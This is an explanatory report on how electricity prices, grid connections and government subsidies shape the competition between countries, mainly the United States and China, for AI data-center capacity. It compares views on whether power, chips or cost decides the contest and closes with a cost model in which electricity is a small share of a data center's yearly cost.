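# Electricity prices, subsidies and the international competition for AI computing

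## What an AI data center needs from a power system

An AI data center is one or more buildings that hold specialized chips for training and running artificial intelligence models. The industry calls the chips' processing capacity "compute", a term that now also covers the data centers. The chips cost about the same everywhere, but electricity prices, electricity taxes and the rules for connecting to the grid differ from country to country, and governments influence all three. Governments that want AI computing in their own countries therefore use electricity policy, such as cheaper power, a tax break or a better place in the queue for a grid connection. People disagree about how much such measures can influence where data centers are built, and some of that disagreement is about how power systems work.

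### One gigawatt for a year

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and energy is the total amount it draws over a period such as a day or a year. The power of a large site is measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. Energy is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit used on electricity bills.

A data center with a capacity of 1 GW would use 8.76 billion kWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), if it ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year. Real sites run below that. McGeady and Riess use a figure of 70 percent in *Great Power Competition*, a survey of national strategies written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which brings the year's total to about 6 TWh. That is as much as about 580,000 average American households use, at the 29 kWh a day given by Ostrovsky (2026)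 in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Each cent added to the price of a kWh costs the site about $61 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

A gigawatt is no longer an unusual size for an AI data center. The size of the largest single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a running collection of the group's findings.

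Gigawatt figures in announcements don't all measure the same thing. Some count only the computing equipment, but even the most efficient large sites need another 10 to 20 percent for cooling and electrical losses, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Others give the power demand of the finished campus, though operators install servers in stages and often reserve more grid capacity than they use at first.

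### What the price contains

An industrial power price is the total a business pays per kWh. It includes the wholesale price paid to power plants, network charges for high-voltage lines and local wires, and taxes and levies. The wholesale price often follows the price of natural gas. It averaged about 9.5 cents per kWh in the European Union in 2025, roughly twice the American level, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*.

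Customers pay different prices for electricity partly because of bargaining power and partly because some cost less to serve. The IEA estimates that recovering the investment in plants and lines usually makes up 40 to 60 percent of a power system's costs. This cost hardly changes with how much electricity is used, so a customer who uses the equipment steadily, day and night, costs less to serve per kWh than one who uses it mainly in the evening. Data centers are steady customers, with an average draw that is typically 75 to 90 percent of their peak.

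The prices in the table below come from *Electricity prices* (2026), a survey by the website GlobalPetrolPrices, and include energy, network charges and taxes for every country.

| Country | Business electricity price, average 2023–2026 (US cents per kWh) |
|---|---|
| China | 9.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 11.0 |
| India | 12.3 |
| United States | 14.8 |
| France | 18.5 |
| Japan | 20.2 |
| Germany | 28.5 |
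| United Kingdom | 44.5 |

Operators of large AI data centers should expect to pay less than these prices, which apply to a firm that uses 1 million kWh a year, or an average of 114 kilowatts. A single rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a cabinet about the size of a refrigerator, can draw 130 kilowatts. The gigawatt site uses about 6,000 times as much electricity as the firm in the survey, and larger customers pay lower prices. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assumes 7.5 cents for American data centers, about half the figure in the table.

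The ranking of countries by electricity price can change for the largest users. In the table, power is a third cheaper in China than in the United States. *The AI boom needs electricity, but Western grids are strained*, published in The Star, gives similar 2024 averages from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, at about 10 cents in China and 15 in the United States. But the IEA also tracks what energy-intensive industries pay, and in 2025 those in the European Union paid about twice the American price and about 50 percent more than the Chinese one. These ratios imply that heavy industry in China paid roughly a third more than its American counterpart. Chinese power is therefore cheaper than American power for the average business, but apparently more expensive for the biggest consumers. Which of these groups an AI data center resembles depends on its contract.

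National averages also hide differences within a region and over time. The Star reports a 230 percent gap in the first half of 2025 between business electricity prices in Finland, the lowest in the European Union, and those in Ireland, the highest. The Chinese business price was 11.5 cents in June 2025, according to *China electricity prices*, well above the average in the table. The survey's figures end in the first quarter of 2026, before the war in Iran had affected most electricity bills.

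### Why cheap power can be out of reach

A data center needs a grid connection, which is the permission and equipment to draw power. A place can have low electricity prices but no connection available, or the reverse. Before connecting a large customer, the grid operator studies whether nearby lines and substations can carry the extra load and, if not, what it would have to build. New transformers take two to three years to arrive. The IEA reports that the whole wait is five or ten years in many places, while a data center can be built in one or two.

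A region can have low electricity prices and still lack the capacity to connect new data centers. Business electricity costs less on average in Canada than in the United States. But when Alberta set out to attract data centers, developers asked for 16 GW of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped them at 1.2 GW. McGeady and Riess describe how the operator around Dublin feared blackouts and stopped approving new data centers until 2028, so even a developer who offered to pay double would have to wait.

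Electricity prices mostly reflect an ordinary year, but a grid has to meet demand in its worst hour, so most networks have spare capacity most of the time. The IEA calculates that if data centers could cut their demand during 0.1 to 1 percent of the hours in a year, today's power systems could take in all the data center capacity it expects through 2035. Some grid operators have begun to offer earlier connections to sites that accept interruptions when supply is short. Operators of very expensive chips may not accept these terms, because their own customers often have contracts that penalize any break in service.

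### Training, inference and distance

Training is the computation that produces a model. Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), as Ostrovsky explains, and companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of chips. No user is waiting for the result, so a training site can be anywhere with power, land and a fast fiber link. These sites are still difficult for the grid to serve, because the chips all compute at the same time and then pause to exchange data, and their combined draw can jump by tens of megawatts in less than a second. Batteries on the site have to absorb the swings.

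Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Somebody is often waiting for the answer, and distance adds a little delay. Light in a glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a data center 2,000 kilometers away adds about 20 milliseconds to the round trip. That delay matters for a machine under remote control, but hardly for a written answer that takes several seconds to generate, and not at all for AI agents that work through a long task with nobody watching. Laws that require data to stay within a country can limit the location of inference more than this delay does.

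The IEA mapped 21 large AI data centers in the United States, of 600 MW to 5 GW each, and found 19 of them within 65 kilometers of the center of a city with at least 100,000 people. This is weak evidence that these sites need to be close to their users, because cities of that size are common and transmission lines, fiber and electricians are also easier to find near them. The IEA concludes that AI data centers can be located more flexibly than ordinary ones.

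Companies can also split a training run across several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

Most of the electricity that AI uses now goes to inference. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), AI-focused data centers consumed about 155 TWh in 2025, while training xAI's large model Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2 percent of that amount. Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the computing that three developers examined by Epoch AI spent on research and development. Even so, frontier training accounts for only a minority of the electricity used by AI data centers.

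### What a government can change

Governments can intervene in half a dozen ways. Some change the price of power, some change how long a site waits for it, and a few mainly change who bears the risk if plans go wrong.

A discounted tariff is the most direct form of support. A regulator or state-owned utility sets a lower rate per kWh for a class of customers, and if that rate is below the cost of supply, taxpayers or the utility's other customers make up the difference. A discount of two cents per kWh would save the gigawatt site about $120 million a year. The state can achieve the same price by refunding part of the bill after the company pays the full rate. Support of this general kind spread after the energy price shock of 2022. It usually depends on a yearly budget, so a company that plans a decade ahead can't rely on it as it would on a long-term contract.

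Tax relief lowers the power price only if it applies to electricity. A tax exemption for servers or profits lowers the total cost of the site but does not change its electricity bill. The IEA counted at least 37 American states with tax incentives for data centers in late 2025, and India added some in its 2026 budget.

Priority connection saves time. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, whereas an American project may have to satisfy several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. France has selected "turnkey" sites for large AI data centers in advance.

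Allowing data centers to generate their own power on site is also meant to save time, though this power usually costs more per kWh than power from the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site gas turbines can bring a data center into operation a year or more sooner. The IEA doubts that this holds at scale, because turbines also have waiting lists, and it calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site's demand.

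New state-built power plants and lines can eventually lower prices and shorten queues, but they take a long time to build. France has committed to raising its electricity generation by 2 percent a year and plans six new reactors, and the Emirates are adding 5 GW of gas power. Much of the benefit to a developer is that the state takes on the risk that the plants won't be needed if the AI boom fades.

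Governments can also use any of these policies to restrict data centers. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 and only recently invited applications again, for 200 megawatts. The Irish government has proposed requiring each new data center to provide generation or storage equal to its own demand, which many American states permit but do not require.

### Where the compute is

The United States leads by every measure, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. It has about half of the world's data center capacity according to the IEA, while McGeady and Riess put the US share at 45 percent and China's at 25 percent. Those figures cover every kind of data center, including those that run email, online banking and film streaming. Such conventional data centers still used about two-thirds of the 485 TWh that all data centers consumed in 2025.

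Advanced AI clusters, groups of AI chips wired together to work on one task, are distributed more unevenly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the United States almost three-quarters of the world total, China 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent. These shares are from May 2025 and may be outdated, because the industry changes quickly. They cover only the clusters that outsiders can identify, and they count clusters by location rather than owner, so a data center in Kenya owned by an American company would count toward Kenya. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. None of these figures separates frontier training from other uses.

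AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, about as much as New York State draws at its peak. That is modest on a global scale, but the load is unevenly distributed. According to Our World in Data, data centers of all kinds use about 5 percent of electricity in the United States, but more than a quarter in Virginia and more than a fifth in Ireland.

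### Two different contests

Talk of countries competing for AI computing can refer to either of two contests, and electricity plays a different part in each.

In one form of competition, several countries try to attract the same project. A company with money and chips might compare France, Finland and the Emirates, and only one of them can win it. France has done well recently. The British company Fluidstack plans a €10 billion, 1 GW data center there, and a Franco-Emirati venture plans another gigawatt for €50 billion. The choice depends on how the countries differ in price, waiting time, taxes and political risk, provided that American export controls let the chips go there.

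The other contest, which describes most of the rivalry between the United States and China, is over how much a country's own companies can build at home. OpenAI is not choosing between Texas and Inner Mongolia, so cheaper electricity in China does not draw projects away from the United States. Each country is limited by whichever input is scarcest at home. If that input were electricity, China would be far ahead. The Star reports that China added roughly 445 GW of generating capacity in the first eleven months of 2025, while the forecast for the United States was 64 GW for the whole year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that China's faster growth in generating capacity might let it outbuild the United States on the largest training clusters.

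The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, since much of its new capacity is solar and wind, which produce less energy per gigawatt than a plant that runs around the clock. More importantly, Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China already has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make, and that it probably made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. If they are right, another hundred gigawatts would add little to China's AI computing, while faster grid connections could add a good deal to AI computing in the United States.

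The two contests are connected. If an American company cannot get power at home, it may build its next site in Abu Dhabi, and other governments can then compete for a project that was not previously open to them.

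## Three views of what national electricity policy can achieve

Most people who argue about electricity and AI hold one of three views about what national electricity policy can achieve. Some think power supply will decide which country leads in AI. Others think chips, money and construction speed matter more, so making power cheaper would change little. A third group considers power subsidies a bad bargain because households and taxpayers end up giving money to very rich companies. The views overlap, and a few organizations hold parts of two.

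### Power supply will decide the contest

American AI companies argue, roughly, that electricity will soon limit how much compute the United States can add. In their view, better models need more compute and therefore more electricity, but American power plants and lines take longer to build than data centers do. They say China builds power infrastructure much faster, and that unless Washington speeds up construction, the largest AI data centers will go abroad or Chinese companies will overtake American ones.

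The numbers for the early steps come mostly from *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Because a handful of American companies compete at the frontier and would want the same, it estimated that frontier training alone would need 20 to 25 GW. Few forecasts count frontier training separately. Anthropic estimated that all American AI, including inference, would need at least 50 GW. It based this on outside forecasts of 80 to 117 GW worldwide in 2028, about half of which the United States would need to keep its present share.

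The company then worked backward from 2028. A gigawatt-scale site takes up to two years to build, and most permits must be granted before construction starts, so a site opening in 2028 needs them by 2026. But federal environmental reviews and local zoning decisions can each take years. Utilities typically need four to six years to approve a new power plant's connection, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. Construction permits in China take three to six months.

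OpenAI popularized the comparison with China. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2025 about an "electron gap" between the two countries. China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. Lehane gave the American figure as 12 percent, which is the US addition as a percentage of China's, though the wording suggests a share of world growth. The letter proposed a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, about double what the United States added in 2024.

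Later figures show a similar gap. The 2025 row in the table below repeats the numbers from The Star. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, a Straits Times article by Yew and Wen (2026), reports that China aims to add 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union's total installed capacity.

| Period | New capacity in China | New capacity in the United States |
|---|---|---|
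| 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW |
| 2025 | 445 GW (first eleven months) | 64 GW (forecast for the year) |
| 2026–2030, average per year | 300 GW (government plan) | 100 GW (OpenAI's proposed target) |

China's plan implies adding capacity more slowly than it did in 2024 and 2025. Even at that pace, China would add three times as much as the United States would if it met OpenAI's target. The gap in electricity generated is smaller than the gap in new capacity. By Yew and Wen's figures, China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025.

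Others share OpenAI's worry. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds some of the largest AI data centers, has called electricity the key constraint on AI growth and predicted that China will far exceed everyone else in computing power. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Congress in 2025 that the United States needed energy of every kind, quickly. Interactive Brokers reported that Goldman Sachs analyst Hongcen Wei also expects reliable and ample power to be a key factor in the race.

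Chinese analysts start from a different problem, which is that American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese-made chips use more electricity for the same work. If electricity is cheap and plentiful, a Chinese company can run more of the weaker chips despite the extra electricity they use. A government that builds enough power can then offset the export controls. Lin Boqiang, who heads an energy policy institute at Xiamen University, makes this case in *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. He calls the rapid building of cheap power a possible workaround to the chip sanctions.

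Zheng gives a price of about 3 US cents per kWh for Chinese data centers, a third of the American level, and credits the calculation to The Washington Post. This price is also less than a third of what the average Chinese business pays, so it probably applies to sites that get discounts or are near cheap power in western China.

The Chinese version of the argument also relies on planning. American utilities mostly build after customers appear, whereas the chairman of State Grid, China's main utility, wants investment to run "moderately ahead of demand". Zheng reports plans to invest a record 5 trillion yuan (about $730 billion) in power grids over five years. In June 2026 the government included AI's electricity needs in its five-year energy plan for the first time, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported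 that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem".

China also moves computing closer to its sources of electricity. Under its Eastern Data, Western Computing program, which dates from 2021, the government steers model training and storage to the western provinces and keeps services that need quick answers near the eastern cities. Building and running a data center in the west costs 50 to 70 percent of what it costs in the east, according to Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026). Part of that saving comes from land, so the total overstates the effect of cheap electricity.

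The supply does look ample. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, a report in the state-owned Global Times, cites official projections that China's computing centers will use around 800 TWh in 2030, up from 170 TWh in 2025. Even if the 1,500 GW of planned capacity ran at only a fifth of its full output on average, a cautious assumption for a mix of solar, wind and other plants, it would produce about 2,600 TWh a year, four times the growth in demand from computing. But factories and electric cars would also draw on this power, and it is unclear how much they would leave for AI.

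Andy Xie, an independent economist in Shanghai, goes further than OpenAI or Lin and argues that the price of electricity will decide the outcome. In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (2026), he argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, like steel or aluminium, and that companies will soon have to sell AI services at close to cost. Xie takes electricity to be the largest part of that cost, so he expects the country with the cheapest reliable power to win the customers. Solar power in China cost about two cents per kWh in 2025, but carrying it from the western deserts to the eastern factories can double the price, so Xie would put the data centers next to the solar farms.

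Xie's argument applies to inference. Xie makes a separate claim about frontier training, that building a model has turned out to be fairly easy and owning one is therefore no longer worth much. This conflicts with OpenAI's and Anthropic's case for more American power, which assumes that the best model is worth a great deal.

### Chips, money and speed matter more than the price of power

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared the cost of electricity with the cost of the hardware it runs. A data center with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year spread over four years. Electricity came to about $560 a year per chip, or 5 percent of that annual cost.

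By these figures, a company that already has its chips would gain more from getting power three weeks sooner than from getting it free for a year. If a government halved the price of electricity, the owner would save $280 per chip each year, and free electricity would save $560. If the chip sat in a finished building for 18 days with no grid connection, the owner would lose about $560 worth of its working life.

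IFP still considers electricity important. Chips this expensive have to run day and night, so they need "firm" power, which does not stop when the wind drops or the sun sets. IFP calls new firm generation the greatest bottleneck for data centers of several gigawatts, and it expects companies to put training wherever enough power is ready. It therefore agrees with OpenAI and Anthropic about the quantity of power but disagrees with Xie about the price.

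Other American researchers also put delay ahead of price. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats "speed-to-power", or how fast a site can get electricity for its chips, as the central principle. According to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, from Works in Progress, the United States has no shortage of energy but struggles to connect new data centers and power plants to the grid. The median wait for power plants seeking a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. If this is right, American developers would gain a lot from faster connections and little from lower electricity prices.

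A few researchers doubt that even the quantity of power is much of a limit. Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued in the December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which publishes its authors' own opinions, not necessarily those of Epoch AI as a whole.

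IFP's arithmetic suggests why they might be right. If electricity is 5 percent of the hardware cost, paying double for it adds only another 5 percent of that cost, so developers can afford expensive alternatives to grid power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip and data center industries, counts 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI data centers on site, though it warns that the path from order to finished project is long.

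A chip shortage is harder to get around in the same way, because the most advanced chips have no second source, even at a higher price. According to *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), an article on the chip shortage from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), power for data centers held AI companies back most in 2024 and 2025, but from 2026 the tightest limit was chip production. Demand for the most advanced manufacturing at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, was about three times what its factories could produce, and a new factory takes two to four years or longer. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, was also in short supply.

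Huxiu's article also cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that the bottleneck moves between parts of the supply chain and had returned to chips. By September, four months later, the market research firm TrendForce expected power and grids to be the next bottleneck, as reported in IT之家's *集邦咨询：AI基建瓶颈正从“缺芯”转向“缺电”* (2026). Both accounts may be correct, because a company waiting for chips in May may then have to wait for a substation when the chips arrive.

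The difference in spending is the other reason to treat electricity as secondary. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, expect Chinese companies to spend a combined $147 billion on AI in 2027. Cheap electricity can't close that gap because, by IFP's figures, the power bill is a small part of the total.

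Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, the commentary that includes Bernstein's estimate, calls the panic about the electron gap overblown. China has had far more power than the United States for years but has been slower to bring new data centers and compute online, which suggests to Bernstein that the chip controls are still a formidable constraint. Most of China's new power also has uses other than AI, according to Reuters. Bernstein expects data centers to take about 3 percent of the country's electricity in 2030, while factories switching from coal and gas and drivers switching to electric cars account for much of the growth. Some of the new supply is wasted. In the first half of 2025, grid operators in Tibet curtailed, or turned away, 34 percent of the region's potential solar output.

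Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has described Chinese data centers that sit "completely empty, fully powered". Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* quotes the remark and places China's bottleneck in silicon and packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI point out in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. At a conference in Beijing, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20 percent, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

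But Bernstein's analysts, who think chips matter most now, also think power could matter most in ten years. AllMind's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, a short summary of a later Bernstein forecast, says China has about 15 percent as much AI compute as the United States today and could catch up by 2035, largely because of its electricity. If American power fell badly short, China could end up with more than three times as much compute as the United States. The forecast assumes that Chinese chips, now about a quarter as efficient as American ones, become more than half as efficient. The two camps may therefore disagree partly because they are looking at different dates.

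The rest of the disagreement may arise because the views focus on different countries. *The Mirror Scarcity* (University of Washington, 2026) describes the United States as short of connected power and China as short of chips. In the region around Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, a new power plant took less than two years to go from application to operation in 2008 and more than eight in 2025. If the paper's description is correct, OpenAI is right about what limits the United States and Bernstein is right about what limits China.

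### Subsidies are a bad bargain

Critics of power subsidies start from how utilities make money. Most Americans buy electricity from a private company with a local monopoly, and regulators let it recover what it spends on plants and lines, plus a profit on that investment. The more a utility builds, the more it earns. Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026), a plan from a progressive advocacy group in Washington, argues that this gives utilities a reason to overbuild and overpay. AI companies with plenty of investors' money now want enormous amounts of new equipment quickly. Utilities build it and raise their prices, so households help pay for grid equipment they did not need.

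The economist Paul Krugman raises the same problem in *AI Is Power-Hungry*. Even if utilities build enough capacity for AI, somebody has to pay for it, and who pays depends on how governments regulate utilities. Krugman accepts that governments must regulate them because a power grid is a natural monopoly, in which nobody would build a second set of wires to compete with the first.

A utility can pass the cost of a data center's cheap rate on to its other customers through their bills without a vote by any legislature. The risk is also long-term. IFP, which wants much more government help for AI power, notes that an energy project usually takes longer to pay for itself than an AI data center stays useful. If the data center closes before the power plant is paid off, someone still has to cover the remaining cost.

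Groundwork Collaborative reports that American energy bills have risen nearly 40 percent since 2020 and that utilities requested a record $31 billion in price increases in 2025. It attributes this partly to AI, but also to an aging grid and decades of deregulation. Electricity prices also differ widely by state. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, reports that inflation-adjusted prices fell in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada between 2019 and 2025.

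Economists who study tax competition, in which governments bid for the same investment, raise a separate objection. Suppose two states want the same 1 GW data center, and the company slightly prefers the first. To be safe, the first state offers a discount of two cents per kWh, which costs about $175 million a year if the site runs at full power around the clock. The second state matches the offer. The company still builds in the first state, which now pays that much every year for a project it would have won if neither state had bid. Yet neither state dares to stop bidding on its own. Good Jobs First, a Washington group that tracks public subsidies to companies, has long raised similar objections to the tax breaks that American states give data centers.

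This objection is strongest if IFP is right about costs, because when electricity costs only 5 percent as much as the hardware, a discount on it will rarely change a company's choice of site. If Xie is right, discounts do affect where companies build, and a government has to weigh the cost of the discount against the data center's economic benefits. OpenAI's Lehane cited an internal analysis in which the first $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure adds more than 5 percent to American economic growth over three years. Households that pay for a data center's substation lose money whether or not the discount changed the company's choice of site, so the complaint about their bills doesn't depend on who is right.

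Like OpenAI, Groundwork Collaborative wants to build more power, but it disagrees about who should pay. Under its plan, AI companies would fund all the new generation and transmission that their data centers need. A new federal authority would plan and finance power lines between regions, and some households would get a temporary rate freeze. The group estimates the plan would cost taxpayers $137 billion over ten years and save households $255 billion. Anthropic also said its proposals should keep prices low for ordinary customers, so the open disagreement is mostly about whether companies should pay the whole cost and whether the state should own more of the grid.

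Data centers became a prominent issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, as Beijing Review noted, mainly because voters worried about household electricity prices, strain on local grids, and water.

### Who gains from each view

Nearly everyone in this debate would benefit if their argument were accepted. In the same letter that described the electron gap, Lehane asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers, and to offer grants, loans and loan guarantees to American industry, including makers of grid equipment. OpenAI had by then committed to 10 GW of data centers through its Stargate project, so it would be among the biggest beneficiaries of a national effort to build power. According to Epoch AI, Stargate had 0.3 GW running by April 2026, at Abilene, Texas. Delays in getting power from the grid may explain some of the shortfall,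 but most of the remaining capacity would have been unfinished by then anyway because projects this large take a long time to build.

Anthropic asked mainly for faster permits, the use of federal land and help with grid connections. These measures cost the government less than tax credits but serve the same commercial need.

Huang warned in November 2025 that China would win the AI race because of cheaper energy and looser rules. Export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell in China, so the company benefits if American officials come to believe that the controls are failing. Huang's remark about empty Chinese data centers with plenty of power supports that view.

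China Daily, Beijing Review and Global Times are state publications, and the idea that abundant power will defeat the chip controls suits a government that wants them lifted. Their account isn't independent of the American AI companies' account, which it closely matches, though the companies draw the opposite lesson. Zheng uses OpenAI's phrase "electron gap" and an American newspaper's estimate of Chinese prices. The figures of 429 and 51 GW also appear, this time dated 2023, in an analysis by Weijin Research that Ma published in translation.

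People who put chips first have interests too. Bernstein sells its research to investors, and SemiAnalysis sells access to the model that produced its count of 75 GW. IFP promotes its own proposal for "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants in return for better security at AI companies. Utilities earn a profit on what they build, so they have reason to welcome high demand forecasts. Groundwork Collaborative favors public power in general, and anger about data centers helps it argue for that.

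These interests matter less for simple counts than for the conclusions people draw from them. The 2025 figures from other sources show a gap about as wide as the one OpenAI reports, so there is little reason to doubt that China builds far more power. The claim that new power plants lead to more AI is doubtful, and OpenAI's need for electricity and Beijing's wish to see the chip controls fail could both bias the arguments for it.

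### The facts in dispute

What national electricity policy can achieve depends largely on electricity's share of the cost of AI computing. Xie calls electricity the main cost, while IFP puts it at a twentieth of the cost of the hardware. A full account of a data center's annual costs, including the price of the newest chips, would show who is closer.

Xie's comparison with aluminium can also be checked against history, since aluminium smelters and Bitcoin miners have both moved in search of cheap power. Whether AI companies would do the same depends on how similar their costs are to those of smelters and miners, and on whether governments that attracted those industries with low prices managed to keep them.

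For the United States, the useful evidence is how companies have chosen between cheaper sites and sites that could get power sooner. If they regularly pay more to get power sooner, price is secondary and the federal government should work on shortening the queue for grid connections.

Lin's argument needs a different kind of evidence. It depends on how much extra electricity a Chinese chip uses for the same work and what that electricity costs at Chinese prices. It also depends on how many of those chips China can make, because cheap electricity doesn't help a company that can't get chips.

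IFP worries that Gulf states will use cheap fuel and trillion-dollar investment funds to draw American AI companies abroad. The announced projects are large, but most data centers do not train frontier models. A better test of this worry is where companies have trained frontier models and whether they chose those places for cheap power.

The argument about bills depends on contracts and utility accounts. A data center that pays for its own lines and plants can lower other customers' bills because it helps cover the grid's fixed costs, but one that pays less than its share raises them.

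IFP also argues that the United States can oversee powerful models and protect them from theft more easily if companies train them there. That makes where electricity is available matter for regulation as well as business. It would matter less if a government could get the same control through the companies that own the models or through the chips they need.

Finally, if governments are bidding against each other for projects that would have gone ahead anyway, they would all save money by agreeing to limit their offers. They would need a way to verify compliance, and a government that believes electricity will decide the AI race has little reason to sign such an agreement.

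## How much of the cost of AI computing is electricity?

Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a large new AI data center in the United States, according to a 2026 cost model from Epoch AI. Chinese industry reports often give 60 to 70 percent. The higher figure leaves out the cost of the chips, so both can be right for the same building.

Epoch AI modeled a typical but hypothetical site owned by a big American cloud company. The site has 1 GW of computing equipment and runs entirely on power bought from the grid. The servers are Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, racks that each hold 72 Blackwell chips.

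### From purchase price to yearly cost

The site costs nearly $38 billion to build, and the owner spends most of that before the chips do any work. Electricity is a yearly expense. To compare the two, Epoch AI converts purchase prices into yearly charges, much as a bank works out the payments on a loan. The owner has to recover the price of a server over its working life, plus the return that lenders and shareholders expect on their money in the meantime:

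yearly charge = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here n is the working life in years and r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require. The number that multiplies the purchase price is the capital recovery factor. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and network equipment, so every $100 of equipment costs the owner $24 a year. That fits a working life of five years with a cost of capital of about 6.5 percent, or six years with about 11 percent. Buildings last longer, so their factor is 0.13.

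The breakdown below comes from 金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Epoch AI's figures.

| Item | Cost per year ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5,020 | 59% |
| Buildings and cooling | 1,390 | 16% |
| Network equipment | 1,170 | 14% |
| Electricity | 594 | 7% |
| Taxes | 143 | 2% |
| Maintenance | 120 | 1% |
| Labor | 40 | 0.5% |
| Substations, land and water | 39 | 0.5% |
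| Total | 8,516 | 100% |

### How the electricity bill adds up

The electricity bill depends on the price of electricity and how much the site uses. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and electrical losses add 0.14 kWh for every kWh the computing equipment uses, and that average power draw is 71 percent of the maximum. On these assumptions, a site with 1 GW of computing equipment uses about 7.1 billion kWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. If the 1 GW included this overhead, the site would use closer to 6 billion kWh.

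The last number is the electricity price, which Epoch AI put at 8.34 cents per kWh. It averaged the states' average industrial prices in 2024, giving more weight to states with more data center projects. At that price, the yearly bill is about $590 million.

The total cost is about $1.20 per kWh of electricity used. Of that, 8 cents pays for the electricity, and most of the rest pays for the machines that use it. If the electricity price rises by one cent per kWh, the owner's total cost rises by $71 million a year, or 0.8 percent. If a government halved the electricity price, the total cost would fall by 3.5 percent.

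Power has become more expensive since 2024, but the increase has little effect on the modeled site's costs. The average American industrial price was 8.71 cents per kilowatt-hour in May 2026, up 5.1 percent in a year, according to theCUBE Research. At that price the site would pay $26 million more, raising its costs by 0.3 percent.

Tax breaks on equipment can be worth more than cheap power. Epoch AI assumes the owner pays no sales tax on servers, because most states exempt data center equipment. A 6 percent sales tax on the servers and network would cost about $370 million a year, more than the owner would save from half-price electricity.

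The model doesn't separate frontier training from inference, since the same chips can do both. As a rough guide to training alone, the 0.31 TWh that xAI used to train Grok 4 would cost about $26 million at Epoch AI's electricity price. At a full cost of $1.20 per kWh, the computing would come to around $370 million. xAI's real costs surely differed, but electricity would have to be many times more expensive to make up most of the cost of a training run.

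### Where 60 to 70 percent comes from

The higher figure is common in China. 李 and 王's *算电协同新变局①|算电协同的战略紧迫性与现实梗阻*, a study for the credit rating agency Dagong, attributes it to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and describes it as a share of total operating cost. Tian and Jiang's *When power meets computing* reports that brokerages estimate electricity at more than half of operating costs.

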